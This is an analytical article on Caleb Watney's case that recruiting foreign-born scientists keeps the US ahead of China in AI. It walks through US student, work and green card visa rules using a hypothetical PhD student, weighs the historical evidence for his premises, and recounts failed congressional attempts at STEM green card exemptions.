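# Caleb Watney's case for skilled immigration as AI and national security policy

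## Caleb Watney and the American visa system for skilled workers

Caleb Watney is an American policy researcher who argues that the United States will stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence and other technologies only if it recruits and keeps foreign-born scientists and engineers. He says recruitment already works fairly well because foreign students want to attend American universities, but immigration law then pushes many of them out.

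Watney studied business at Sterling College and took a master's degree in economics at George Mason University, where he was a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center. He then worked on technology policy at the right-leaning R Street Institute before becoming director of innovation policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, which has long had ties to centrist Democrats. He held that job when he gave the radio interview that Ben-Achour and Conlon (2021) published as *Boosting American innovation might involve immigration reform*. "We end up training them," he said of foreign scientists, "and then forcing a lot of them to go back home."

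Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, in 2022. As co-CEO, he managed its work on skilled immigration, AI and metascience (the study of how to fund and organize research). He left in 2026 for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to its announcement, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he leads its US AI policy work, including the grants, and a fund for economic growth. The announcement also describes Coefficient Giving as an early supporter of IFP and praises the think tank, its own grantee, for an "incredible track record". Watney now oversees grants in a field where IFP works. IFP's immigration research continues under Jeremy Neufeld, its director of immigration policy.

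### From student visa to work visa

A hypothetical student, Kavya, can illustrate how the visa system Watney wants to change works. She was born in Pune, is finishing a PhD in machine learning at an American university, and would like to stay in the United States.

She came on an F-1 student visa, which has no annual cap. A university admitted her, and a consular officer approved the visa. A PhD often takes five or six years, but Ma and Hollingsworth (2026) report in *Trump administration proposes a $70,000 fee for international students to work* that the administration finalized a rule in the summer of 2026 to stop students from staying more than four years without federal approval.

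After graduating, Kavya can work on the same visa through Optional Practical Training (OPT), in a job directly related to her field. An official at her university recommends her, and U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), grants the work permit. She gets 12 months, plus another 24 because her degree is in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), according to DHS's summary of the rules in *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026). OPT has no cap either. About 67% of foreign PhD graduates use it, according to the Institute for Progress' *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026), which takes the figure from government student records.

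That could change quickly. In October 2026, DHS proposed in *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) to charge universities $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later one, to "combat fraud" and protect American workers. Kavya's university would owe $100,000 if she used all three years, and it might well decide not to recommend her.

To stay longer, she needs an H-1B, the main temporary visa for graduate-level jobs, and her employer has to apply for it. The first cap she faces is Congress's annual limit of 85,000 new H-1Bs for non-exempt employers, of which 20,000 are reserved for people with a master's degree or doctorate from an American university. Neufeld (2025) reports in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy* that employers filed more than 358,000 registrations in the spring of 2025, over four for every place. USCIS therefore chooses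 among them by lottery.

Until 2026 the draw was random, and Neufeld put the odds at just under one in three. At one in three, a candidate who enters three times has about a 30% chance of losing every time. Since February 2026 a new rule has weighted the draw by pay. It favors people who earn more "relative to their professions", as the Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B FAQ* (2025) put it when DHS first proposed the change, so a new PhD with a large salary can still rank as junior within a highly paid occupation. Kavya's pay may therefore help her less than she expects. Her employer may also have to pay a large fee. Two federal judges blocked a $100,000 H-1B fee in June and September 2026, and in August DHS proposed another, of $103,265, according to Xinhua's *U.S. gov't proposes 70,000-USD fees for int'l student work program* (2026).

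Universities and nonprofit or government research institutes are exempt from the H-1B cap, so Kavya could avoid the lottery by taking a postdoctoral post. Many people seem to do this. Neufeld cites a study by the economists Catalina Amuedo-Dorantes and Delia Furtado, who found that once the cap began to bind in 2004, foreign graduates became significantly more likely to work in academia, even outside their own field of study.

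An H-1B visa lasts three years, and the employer can renew it once. After that, the worker can extend it a year at a time, but only while waiting for a green card on an approved petition. In the 2021 interview, Watney complained that the visa ties its holder to one employer, which weakens the worker's bargaining position over wages and conditions. The visa also makes it hard to start a company, because an H-1B holder has to be an employee whom someone else could fire.

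Someone with a strong enough record can apply for an O-1A instead of an H-1B. The O-1A is a temporary visa for people of extraordinary ability in fields such as science and business. It has no cap or lottery, and USCIS judges the evidence case by case. It lasts three years, and holders can renew it a year at a time without limit. According to Neufeld, only about 10,000 people a year get one. Kavya may be too early in her career to qualify, and Neufeld notes that many founders can meet the standard only after their company has succeeded, which is too late to help them start it.

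Even if a worker qualifies for the O-1A, it only spares her the H-1B lottery. The O-1A is temporary, and it gives her no claim to permanent residence, however often she renews it. For a green card, she would still need a separate petition in an employment-based category. One of those categories, the EB-1A, is sometimes confused with the O-1A because it also requires "extraordinary ability", but it is a different application and its green cards are capped. Workers born in India wait in the same green card line whether they hold an O-1A or an H-1B.

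### The green card queue

Three employment-based categories are for people who qualify through their skills or their job. EB-1 covers people with extraordinary ability, outstanding professors and researchers, and certain multinational executives. EB-2 covers people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability, and EB-3 covers other professionals and workers. A new PhD with an ordinary industry job would usually go through EB-2.

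That route normally begins with labor certification, the Labor Department's finding that no qualified American is available and that the job pays the prevailing wage. The employer first asks the department to determine that wage, which takes three to eight months, and then recruits for at least 60 days before filing the application. In August 2026, an ordinary review of the application took 403 days on average. *Employment-Based Immigration Backlogs and Waiting Times* (2026), the source of these figures, puts the whole process at two to three years. It was published by the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that considers the present limits too low.

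If a qualified American answers the advertisement, the application fails. If Kavya changes employers, the new one generally has to restart the certification, but she keeps her place in the queue once USCIS has approved a petition for her. It is doubtful that the procedure protects anyone well. American Affairs' *Reforming Skilled Immigration for an Era of Great Power Competition* (2024) points out that most of the sponsored workers already hold the job their employer is supposedly recruiting for.

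EB-1A applicants do not need certification, and neither do EB-2 applicants who obtain a "national interest waiver" or whose occupation is on Schedule A, the Labor Department's shortage list. The exemption saves them perhaps two years of paperwork, but they must still wait in the queue with other applicants.

In 1990, Congress set a minimum of about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year. The total can be higher because family visas left unused in one year pass to the employment categories in the next. For fiscal 2026 it was 186,317, according to the State Department's *Visa Bulletin September 2026* (2026). In an ordinary year, the EB-1, EB-2 and EB-3 categories get 40,040 green cards each, or about 120,000 together. More than half of these go to workers' spouses and children, which leaves fewer than 60,000 for the workers themselves.

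U.S. law also limits green cards by country. Under the U.S. Code's *Numerical limitations on individual foreign states*, people born in any one country may receive at most 7% of the family-preference and employment visas combined. With 226,000 family visas and 140,000 employment visas, that makes 25,620 per country, and the ceiling is the same for Iceland as for India. When a country reaches its ceiling, another clause divides its visas proportionally among the categories. India's share of the employment visas then comes to about 9,800, and its share of EB-2 to about 2,800. Most accounts describe the limit as 7% of employment-based green cards, which is roughly how it works out.

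The statute contains two exceptions that matter for Kavya. First, if a category has more visas in a quarter than other qualified applicants can use, the country limit stops applying to that category for the rest of the quarter. These leftover visas probably explain why Indians received 4,407 EB-2 green cards in fiscal 2016 instead of 2,800. The limit is based on country of birth, not citizenship, so becoming a Canadian citizen would not help her. But under the second exception, if her husband were born in Canada, she could be counted against Canada's limit where necessary to keep the couple together.

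Demand is far greater. The foundation estimates that in the same fiscal year USCIS approved EB-2 petitions covering 98,594 Indians, including family members, and that more than 90,000 people joined the line in that category alone. By December 2025 the backlog across EB-1, EB-2 and EB-3 had reached an estimated 1,264,495 people, of whom 996,599 were Indian. Neufeld put the backlog above one million in October 2025. He describes these as approved petitions, but his figure probably includes families too, because the foundation reaches its total only by adding an estimate for spouses and children to the government's count of workers.

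The State Department manages the line by publishing cutoff dates each month. Kavya's place in it depends on her priority date, which is the day the Labor Department receives her employer's application or, if she needs no certification, the day USCIS receives the petition. She can get a green card only when that date is earlier than the cutoff for her category and country. The table combines the foundation's estimates for Indians with the December 2026 cutoffs from Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026).

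| Category | Indians waiting, December 2025 | Cutoff date, December 2026 | Estimated wait for someone who applies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1 | 51,619 | February 1, 2023 | 4 to 5 years |
| EB-2 | 731,566 | November 1, 2013 | 179 years |
| EB-3 | 213,414 | January 22, 2014 | 38 years |

The 179-year figure comes from dividing the 731,566 people in the backlog by about 4,090, the average number of EB-2 green cards Indians received each year from fiscal 2016 to 2018. Nobody will wait that long, because people will give up, leave the country, die or move to another category. Extra visas will also arrive in some years, as more than 280,000 did between fiscal 2020 and 2024, though the backlog still grew over that period. The figure is better read as a measure of how far demand exceeds supply than as a forecast.

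That figure also doesn't apply to some of the people Watney cares about most. If Kavya's research is good enough for EB-1, her wait falls to four or five years, which is long but manageable. The longest waits are for engineers and scientists who are very good but not demonstrably extraordinary. The foundation found no EB-2 queue in August 2026 for applicants from countries other than India and China.

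If Kavya's date ever comes up, USCIS decides her final application. Most people file it from inside the United States, and Neufeld reports that 75% of employment-based green cards in 2023 went to people already there. In a May 2026 memo, USCIS told its officers to treat approvals of applications filed from inside the country as "extraordinary discretionary relief". Samson (2026) reports in *Trump admin walks back green card memo as Asian backlogs loom* that DHS then played the memo down as a restatement of existing law.

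### What only Congress can change

Federal statute sets the annual caps of 140,000 employment-based green cards and 85,000 H-1B visas, and the 7% per-country limit on green cards. It also defines the visa categories, so only Congress could create a dedicated visa for startup founders. An administration controls most of the rest. Its agencies decide what evidence proves extraordinary ability, how broadly to interpret "national interest", which occupations belong on Schedule A, how to rank H-1B candidates and how many staff to assign to applications.

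The STEM extension of OPT exists only by regulation. DHS introduced it in 2008. A federal court threw that rule out because the public had had no chance to comment, and DHS issued a new one in 2016, which an appeals court upheld in 2022. The Center for Immigration Studies, a group that wants less immigration, recounts this history in *OPT Needs to End* and concludes from it that the Trump administration can undo a rule that an earlier administration made.

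In the 2021 interview, Watney welcomed President Biden's revival of the International Entrepreneur Rule, which lets founders stay for two and a half years if they have raised $250,000 from a qualified American investor. The Obama administration had created the program in its last days, and the first Trump administration froze it after about ten applications. Watney worried that students and investors would not plan around a program that the next president could freeze again, so he wanted Congress to write it into law. IFP's *High-Skilled Immigration* page calls for "both legislation and executive action".

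The green card cap also limits what executive action can do. If USCIS grants national interest waivers more freely, more researchers like Kavya can skip labor certification, but they join an EB-2 line with the same supply of green cards. An administration can let more people stay only where no cap binds, which means OPT, the O-1A and H-1Bs at exempt institutions, and all of those are temporary. In 2021, Watney preferred that Congress exempt people with STEM doctorates from American universities from the green card cap, which he called the easiest and best way to let them stay.

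## The argument that foreign talent keeps America ahead of China in AI

Watney made his case at most length in "The Egghead Gap", an essay in the Winter 2021 issue of The New Atlantis (2021), a journal about technology and society. He repeated much of it in 2023 on the Federalist Society's *Tech Roundup Episode 21*, a podcast from a conservative legal group. He doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs five:

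1. A few exceptional people drive research at the frontier.
2. Most of those people are born outside the United States.
3. American AI depends on them.
4. Recruiting them weakens China relative to the United States.
5. American leadership lets a democracy shape the technology.

The claim about weakening China has the least support, and most of the reforms Watney wants would make sense without it.

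### 1. A few exceptional people drive frontier research

When Watney wrote the essay, governments could borrow very cheaply, so he thought they could afford laboratories and computers, but he wrote that "the world's geniuses are inherently scarce". Talent also attracts talent, and he argues that people in the resulting clusters become more productive than they would be alone. On the podcast, he added that much of what engineers know never gets written down. He said China had spent billions of dollars trying to copy Taiwan's chip industry and had largely failed because it lacked people with that unwritten knowledge.

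His evidence is mostly historical. In The New Atlantis, he describes three waves of scientists who came to America from its rivals. Jewish and dissident scholars fled Germany and Austria in the 1930s, and several worked on the atomic bomb. Watney cites the economist Fabian Waldinger's finding that this group included 15% of German physicists, whose publications drew 64% of the citations to German physics. After the war, Operation Paperclip brought over about 1,600 German scientists, including Wernher von Braun, later the chief architect of the Saturn V moon rocket. The Soviet Union took between 2,000 and 3,000, but Watney thinks the Americans may have got the best. Finally, as the Soviet Union weakened, American universities bid against each other for its mathematicians.

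Watney credits these arrivals with America's rise in science. Americans won or shared three of the thirty physics Nobel Prizes awarded between 1901 and 1933, and about two thirds of those awarded from 1934 to 2020. But much else changed after 1933. The war wrecked European universities and left the United States by far the richest country. Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, noted that careful quantitative studies find the dismissals "only contributed mildly" to Germany's loss of the scientific lead to America.

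The evidence from chemistry is better. Watney reports that German émigrés led to a 31% increase in patents by American inventors. The figure comes from *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013), which compared 60 classes of patents in which émigré chemists were active with 106 in which only other German chemists were. After 1933, patenting by American inventors grew 31% more in the émigrés' classes. The émigrés might have picked promising fields, so the economists also ran the comparison using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, which raised the estimate to 71%. Allowing for trends already under way in each class lowered the estimate more than any other check. The study covers only 26 émigré chemists, of whom 13 held American patents.

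Watney takes this as proof that the refugees made native-born scientists more productive. Moser and colleagues found no such gain among inventors already working in the émigrés' fields. The increase came from newcomers to those fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. This is arguably better for a country that recruits scientists, since it ends up with more inventors, but the mechanism differs from the one in Watney's essay.

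The evidence gives less support to the idea of clusters. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) studied the scientists who stayed in Germany and found that their output fell when they lost a co-author, but not when they lost colleagues in the same department, even very good ones. In the 2009 draft, losing an average co-author cut a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, and many of those co-authors worked at other universities.

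The evidence from the Soviet mathematicians is worse still. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran found that the total output of mathematicians already in America shrank after the newcomers arrived. The Soviets' own work made up for the loss, but there was no sign that they greatly increased the field's output overall. Moser and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have competed for journal space and other resources that were fixed in the short run. It's unclear which case AI resembles. AI companies can hire much faster than mathematics departments, but their researchers also compete for a limited supply of computing power.

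The refugees of the 1930s also differ from a student like Kavya. The émigré chemists were 45 on average and had records anyone could look up, whereas admitting a 23-year-old to a PhD program is a bet. Germany had expelled the émigrés, so it lost their work entirely. Today's migrants choose among several countries and can go home, and China pays some of them to return.

The United States was not a particularly keen recruiter at the time either. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton did seek out refugees, as Watney says. But after war broke out, barely 10% of the Jews on visa waiting lists could meet the financial requirements, and the chemical company DuPont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. The episode is good evidence that a small number of scientists can matter a lot, but weaker evidence about what a recruitment policy would achieve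 when the rival country wants to keep its scientists.

### 2. Most of those people are born abroad

On the podcast, Watney said the United States has around 4% of the world's population, so "naively" only about 4% of the world's geniuses will be born there. He compared the country to the University of Alabama's football team, which might still be very good if it recruited only from Alabama but would not dominate the sport.

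America's 4% share of the world's population understates its share of top researchers because, as Watney himself says, talent is spread roughly evenly across the world but opportunity is not. A gifted child in a rich country with strong universities is more likely to become a scientist. At NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, about 12% of the researchers in 2025 had begun their studies in the United States, down from 20% in 2019. So Watney is right that most top researchers come from elsewhere.

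The football analogy is less helpful to Watney because a team has a fixed number of places, so every recruit from Texas takes one from a player born in Alabama. Opponents of skilled immigration say roughly the same thing happens to American workers. Watney disagrees, arguing that skilled immigrants start companies at unusually high rates and bring ideas that make Americans more productive.

Watney's opponents mostly reply that America should train its own citizens. Vice President JD Vance argued this in a television interview in May 2025, using one of Watney's examples. Newsmax (2025) reported him as saying that some German and Jewish scientists had helped with the space program but that it was built "mostly by American citizens". The Hill's *Wall Street Journal slams Vance's foreign student stance as 'false choice'* quotes him as rejecting the idea that the country has to "import a foreign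 class of servants and professors", though Newsmax printed "[students]" in place of "servants".

Vance is probably right about the space program's workforce, but this doesn't contradict Watney, whose claim is about a few people like von Braun. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board objected more simply that the United States can train Americans and admit foreigners at the same time.

The Daily Signal's *Trump, Harvard, and the Brain-Drain Myth* offers a version of the self-sufficiency argument that is harder to answer. The conservative outlet agrees that America should court exceptional minds, but it objects to the much larger number of students who are merely talented, arguing that they give the country an excuse for letting Americans waste their abilities. This points to a gap in Watney's case. He argues from Einstein and von Braun, but on the podcast he regretted the failure of a much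 broader 2022 proposal, which would have exempted people with STEM master's degrees and doctorates from the green card cap. The obvious defense is that nobody can reliably identify a future von Braun at 25, so a country has to admit many able people to get a few great ones. That seems somewhat plausible, but the studies of famous refugees don't establish it.

Population size gives Watney a better argument. *The US-China Tech Wars*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that relying mainly on home-grown talent worked in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal populations. But China now has about four times as many people as the United States. Watney adds that China has little history of immigration and that foreigners find it hard to settle there, so America can recruit from the whole world in a way that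 China can't.

Some who accept all this still think recruitment gets too much attention. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, a 2026 commentary, calls importing talent a "short-term workaround" and blames American culture and schooling for the shortage of home-grown scientists. It notes that American students' mathematics scores have fallen to where they were two decades ago. Better schools would help, but a child who benefits from a reform in 2027 won't finish a doctorate until the 2040s, so schooling can't replace recruitment if the contest with China over AI will be decided in the next several years.

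### 3. American AI depends on them

According to the Institute for Progress' *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025), published while Watney was co-CEO, 25 of the 42 American companies (60%) on Forbes' 2025 list of leading AI startups had at least one immigrant founder. OpenAI's immigrant founders include Elon Musk, born in South Africa, Ilya Sutskever, born in the Soviet Union, and Wojciech Zaremba, born in Poland. The most immigrant founders came from India, with nine, followed by China, with eight.

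Counting every company with at least one immigrant founder makes the immigrant share look larger than it is, since a company with four American founders and one immigrant counts in full. CSET's *Most of America's "Most Promising" AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders* found that 66% of the companies on the 2019 list had an immigrant founder, but that immigrants were only 42% of all the founders. The National Foundation for American Policy found that 65% of companies on the 2023 list had one, so the share of companies has held roughly steady or slipped a little.

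These counts can't show how many of the companies would exist without their immigrant founders. Some probably would, because many also had American founders. CSET's older data do support one part of Watney's case. An estimated 72% of the immigrant founders first arrived on student visas, so the rules for students and recent graduates affect who later starts companies.

Dependence on foreign talent is easier to see among researchers. Brookings reports that people on temporary visas earned 59% of American doctorates in computer science in 2021. Most seem to stay. The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) cites CSET research that found, using 2017 data, that at least 65% of international STEM PhDs in every graduating class since 2000 had remained in the country. Among AI PhDs who left and answered an earlier CSET survey, a third said that immigration constraints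 were highly relevant to their decision. That is a large share, but it also suggests that most of those who leave would do so even under better visa rules.

The data on where top researchers come from and where they work have changed quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and identified 100 who had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which used the 2022 conference, found that the United States was still the top destination for leading AI researchers and had 60% of the top AI institutions. People who had been undergraduates in America or China made up 75% of the top researchers at American institutions, up from 58% in 2019.

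In 2025, half of the researchers at NeurIPS had begun their studies in China, up from 29% in 2019. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nine of the ten most common undergraduate institutions were Chinese and about three fifths of those who began in China continued their studies there. The proportion who remained in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2025.

Conference papers are an imperfect measure, particularly since leading American AI companies now keep much of their best work secret, but the trend is large enough to matter for Watney's argument. The United States now has more reason to recruit Chinese researchers because they make up more of the field. However, fewer of them leave China, and faster green cards would do nothing for those who already have good jobs there.

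### 4. Recruiting them weakens China

Watney describes talent as something great powers take from one another. His main example from China is the Thousand Talents Plan, a program that offers Chinese scientists abroad incentives to return. He also quotes a 2020 Brookings report, according to which Chinese officials see America's ability to attract and keep Chinese talent as "a serious impediment to their technological ambitions". In March 2025, IFP went further and suggested that the Defense Department identify researchers worth poaching from Chinese AI labs.

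The economist Noah Smith answered the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in *Can we actually "brain-drain" China?* He liked the essay and most of its proposals, but he separated three objectives that he thought Watney had run together:

- attracting skilled immigrants to boost the American economy
- attracting them to strengthen American innovation relative to China's
- draining China of its best scientists and engineers to gain a competitive advantage

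Smith thinks a stronger economy and more innovation require almost the same policy, which is to attract as many foreign scientists as possible. He calls the research behind this "not ambiguous", which is too strong. He leaves Borjas and Doran off his list of studies, and the paper he lists first is by Moser and colleagues, who describe the results for present-day immigrants as "ambiguous". Smith disagrees with Watney mainly about draining China of talent, which he expects to fail for two reasons.

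One objection is that China produces more new STEM PhDs than the United States, and Smith says any brain drain would be "a sip from that mighty torrent". This supply is partly a result of government policy. In *China's Approach to Tech Talent*, Zwetsloot describes a large expansion of Chinese higher education from 1999 and a 2020 pilot program to steer students toward fields such as advanced chips. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model rivaled American systems in January 2025, built that model with a team that Brookings says was educated entirely in China. Recruiting Chinese students from American campuses would therefore not have taken anyone from that team.

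Smith's other reason is that emigration usually helps the country that people leave. The chance to work abroad encourages more people to get an education, and some emigrants return with skills, contacts and money. Those who stay abroad still collaborate with former colleagues. Smith cites a study by Qingnan Xie and Richard Freeman, who found that papers by Chinese scientists abroad gained about twice as many citations as other papers of the same age. Papers written in China were especially likely to cite them, and Xie and Freeman concluded that the research done abroad had contributed to China's scientific catch-up between 2000 and 2015. Smith regards Nazi Germany as an exception because it drove its scientists out.

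Smith writes that in ordinary times both countries gain from this exchange. It becomes a problem only if the United States is in a zero-sum contest with China, as the case for draining China of talent assumes.

Xie and Freeman studied scientists who publish, and it isn't clear how well their result carries over to AI. A researcher at a secretive American company shares less with colleagues in China than a professor does. But when such a researcher moves back, they take a good deal of unwritten knowledge with them, which Watney himself says is the hardest kind to copy. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives two examples of researchers who returned. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went home to found Moonshot AI, one of China's leading AI companies. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese technology company Tencent, where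 he became chief AI scientist. Better visas might keep more people like them in America, so their returns partly support Watney's case, but they also give reason to doubt that training Chinese researchers reliably works against China.

Some transfers are illegal. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, Simon (2026) accepts that theft of intellectual property and undisclosed conflicts of interest are real problems. He wants tighter controls on sensitive research with military uses, but argues that excluding people by nationality would be "strategic self-harm" because it would shrink American research, send talent elsewhere and push China to develop its own capacity faster.

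Earlier investigations give some support to this. Smith quotes the writer Dan Wang on the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign that began in late 2018. Only about a quarter of its cases involved alleged spying or intent to steal secrets, and many of the others concerned scientists who had failed to disclose Chinese funding or affiliations. In a survey by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, 42% of Chinese scientists said that the campaign and other FBI investigations had affected their plans to stay. Wang also notes that the share of Chinese students abroad who return rose from 25% in 2005 to 64% in 2018, by the Chinese government's count. Better jobs in China are a more likely cause of that rise than the initiative, which had barely begun by 2018.

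Smith therefore sees a dilemma, because welcoming Chinese scientists lets ideas leak to China, while policing them closely drives them away. He would have the president invite defectors by openly offering asylum, permanent residence and eventually citizenship to Chinese scientists and engineers who want to escape political repression. He argues that people who leave for that reason would be unlikely to help Chinese state enterprises, and that Beijing might cut off their contacts for fear of subversive ideas. He would combine the offer with a stronger effort against anti-Asian hate crime.

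The idea is appealing, but its effect would probably be small. American law grants asylum to people with a well-founded fear of persecution, and a scientist who merely resents censorship may not qualify. Many would also have family in China whom the government could threaten. Spies would have good reason to pose as defectors. If a few hundred excellent researchers came anyway, they could help American AI a lot, though China would still have many others.

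### 5. American leadership lets a democracy shape the technology

Finally, Watney argues that it matters who leads because societies can choose which technologies to develop and how, but only countries at the frontier get to make those choices. His AI example comes from the researcher Tim Hwang. Many people expected China to have an advantage because it has more people and few limits on collecting their data. Hwang argued that America could offset this by investing in methods that need less data or learn from simulations, which would also be better for privacy.

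The example is somewhat dated, because companies trained the language models that now dominate AI largely on text from the internet, and China's access to its citizens' personal data has not been decisive. The general point that early choices can set a technology's direction still holds. But it supports Watney's conclusion only if American companies and officials use their lead to make better choices, which he mostly assumes.

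His other example is gene editing. A Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, altered the genomes of twin girls, and Watney argues that America could make such experiments less likely by drawing top researchers into laboratories that follow its ethical standards. But He Jiankui had earned his doctorate at Rice University and worked at Stanford before returning to China, where a court later sent him to prison. His years in America did not prevent the experiment, though he might have behaved differently if he had stayed.

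Watney also considers whether he has overestimated China. Its birth rate has fallen sharply, it struggles to absorb immigrants, and its officials like targets that are easy to count, such as a plan to publish fifty world-class AI textbooks. Americans feared in the 1980s and 1990s that Japan would overtake them, and then Japan stagnated. Watney argues that even if the United States recruits more scientists and China stagnates too, "America will be the better for it".

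This is a reasonable answer for policies that would be worthwhile even without a rival, such as letting more AI researchers stay after their PhDs. It works less well for measures meant mainly to hurt China, such as poaching people from Chinese labs, which costs money and carries some risk of espionage. It also makes the case depend more on the economic benefits of skilled immigration, and restrictionists dispute how far American workers share in those.

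## Proposals for green cards, O-1 visas and recruitment, and what became of them

Congress came closest to adopting Watney's preferred reform in 2022, when the House voted to exempt foreign scientists with doctorates from the green card cap. The Senate never agreed, and no similar bill has become law since. Proposals that didn't need Congress did somewhat better under President Biden, but they mostly help people get temporary visas or join the green card queue sooner.

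### Exempting scientists from the green card cap

If Congress exempted Kavya, her green card would not count toward the cap of 140,000 employment-based green cards. The 7% country limit would not apply to her either, because it covers only capped categories. She would still need an approved petition, but she would no longer wait behind more than 700,000 other people from India, who would also gain slightly from her leaving the line.

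The version that Watney praised in 2021 was part of President Biden's immigration bill and covered anyone with a STEM doctorate from an accredited American university. According to Law360, the bill would also have stopped counting workers' spouses and children against the cap, probably more than doubling the green cards available. This second change would have helped many more people than the first, including engineers without doctorates. But according to Schwarber (2022) in *White House Tweaks Visa Rules to Attract Scientists, Seeks Broader Reforms*, the bill had no Republican cosponsors and never got through committee.

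House Democrats tried again in early 2022 with the America COMPETES Act, their version of what became the CHIPS and Science Act. Its green card exemption also covered people with doctorates from comparable foreign universities, according to the National Immigration Forum's *COMPETES Act Bill Analysis* (2022). The Hill's *The advantages of foreign STEM students staying in the US* explains that a separate provision would have created a visa for about 3,000 startup founders a year. Watney had also wanted Congress to create a founder visa. He later said on the Federalist Society podcast that the House had passed the green card exemption on a party-line vote and extended it to master's graduates.

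Kevin McCarthy, then the House Republican leader, objected that the bill offered unlimited green cards to groups such as professors and researchers, whom he called "a documented source of Chinese espionage". Schwarber notes that most prosecutions of academics did not allege spying, as in the China Initiative generally.

In the Senate, the Texas Republican John Cornyn supported the exemption, but Chuck Grassley of Iowa blocked it. Grassley told Gilmer and Cohen, in *Science, Technology Immigration Measure Gets Eleventh-Hour Plea*, that immigration bills did not belong in other bills. He also argued that helping a small group of immigrants would make comprehensive reform less likely. Bordelon and Mueller (2022) report in *Biden wants an industrial renaissance. He can't do it without immigration reform* that Biden officials gave him a classified briefing on the national security consequences,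 but he didn't change his mind.

Grassley may not have been decisive. Gilmer and Kreighbaum report in *STEM Immigration Measure Hits Dead End as Competition Hopes Dim* that talks between the House and Senate stalled over the whole package, and Senate leaders moved a much smaller bill built around subsidies for chip factories. That bill also left out the founder visa and an expansion of job training grants. The chip companies did little to save the exemption. Bordelon and Mueller report that nine of them planned an open letter asking for green card reform but withdrew it at the last minute, after publicly lobbying for the subsidies for months.

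Watney warned that the subsidies would be wasted without foreign engineers. On the podcast in 2023, he pointed to a delay at Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's Arizona plant as early confirmation. The delay is fairly weak evidence for the green card exemption, which would have helped recruit workers with advanced degrees but not technicians. Intel officials said that about 70% of the jobs at their first Ohio factories would be for technicians with two-year degrees, and that about 15% of factory workers need a master's or doctorate.

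Supporters then turned to the annual defense bill. In July 2022, California Democrat Zoe Lofgren proposed a narrower exemption for people with doctorates in fields important to national security. Gilmer, in *STEM Immigration Pathway Gets Fresh Life in Defense Proposal*, reported that these fields included AI. The House Rules Committee kept the amendment off the floor because its fees counted as a tax, which raised a dispute over committee jurisdiction, according to Roll Call's *Defense bill could be best shot for immigration changes* (2022). That autumn, Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Mike Rounds offered a Senate amendment for people with American master's degrees or doctorates and a related job offer. Sponsors saw the weeks after the midterm elections as their best opportunity for some time, Wilt (2022) reported in *Plan to Grant More Green Cards to STEM Graduates Resurfaces*, but that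 attempt also failed.

Watney thinks the two parties have swapped positions. He said in 2023 that for about a decade, some Republicans would have passed skilled immigration measures separately, while Democrats held them back to get a comprehensive bill. Then Democrats became willing to pass them separately, and Republicans began tying them to border policy.

The events of 2022 mostly fit this account. Cornyn complained that chaos at the border made the subject hard to discuss, and Grassley was making an argument that Democrats had made before. But McCarthy was worried about spying, which border funding would not address. Mark Warner, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, also said that neither party had "completely clean hands" and admitted that his own had held back STEM visas as a "sweetener" to win Republican votes for a path to citizenship.

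Voters are probably not the main obstacle. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus 2025) cites a 2024 Pew poll in which 71% of Trump supporters and 87% of Harris supporters favored admitting more highly skilled immigrants. But few people vote on this issue, and opponents of admitting more immigrants can punish a politician. Breitbart, a right-wing news site, attacked Cornyn after he told a Democratic colleague that immigration would be next.

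Watney hoped that Representative Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of a new House committee on China, could persuade his party to support skilled immigration. In December 2023, the committee recommended work authorization for technologists from allied countries, such as members of NATO or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It also wanted intelligence officials to help screen high-risk researchers, according to the Computing Research Association's *House Committee Releases Report to "Reset" Relationship with China* (2024). This was much less than Watney wanted, because the committee proposed work permits rather than green cards, and India, where most people in the green card queue were born, belongs to neither alliance. The committee also had no power to introduce legislation.

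Senators Durbin and Rounds introduced the current bill, the *Keep STEM Talent Act of 2025*, in April 2025. It would exempt people with a STEM master's degree or doctorate from an American university, along with their spouses and children, from the green card caps. Each worker would need an approved labor certification and a related job that pays more than the median for that occupation and area. Kavya would still spend two or three years on certification, but she could then get her green card without waiting in the line for Indian applicants. The pay rule addresses the complaint that employers want cheap labor, but it could exclude some new PhDs because the median includes people with decades of experience.

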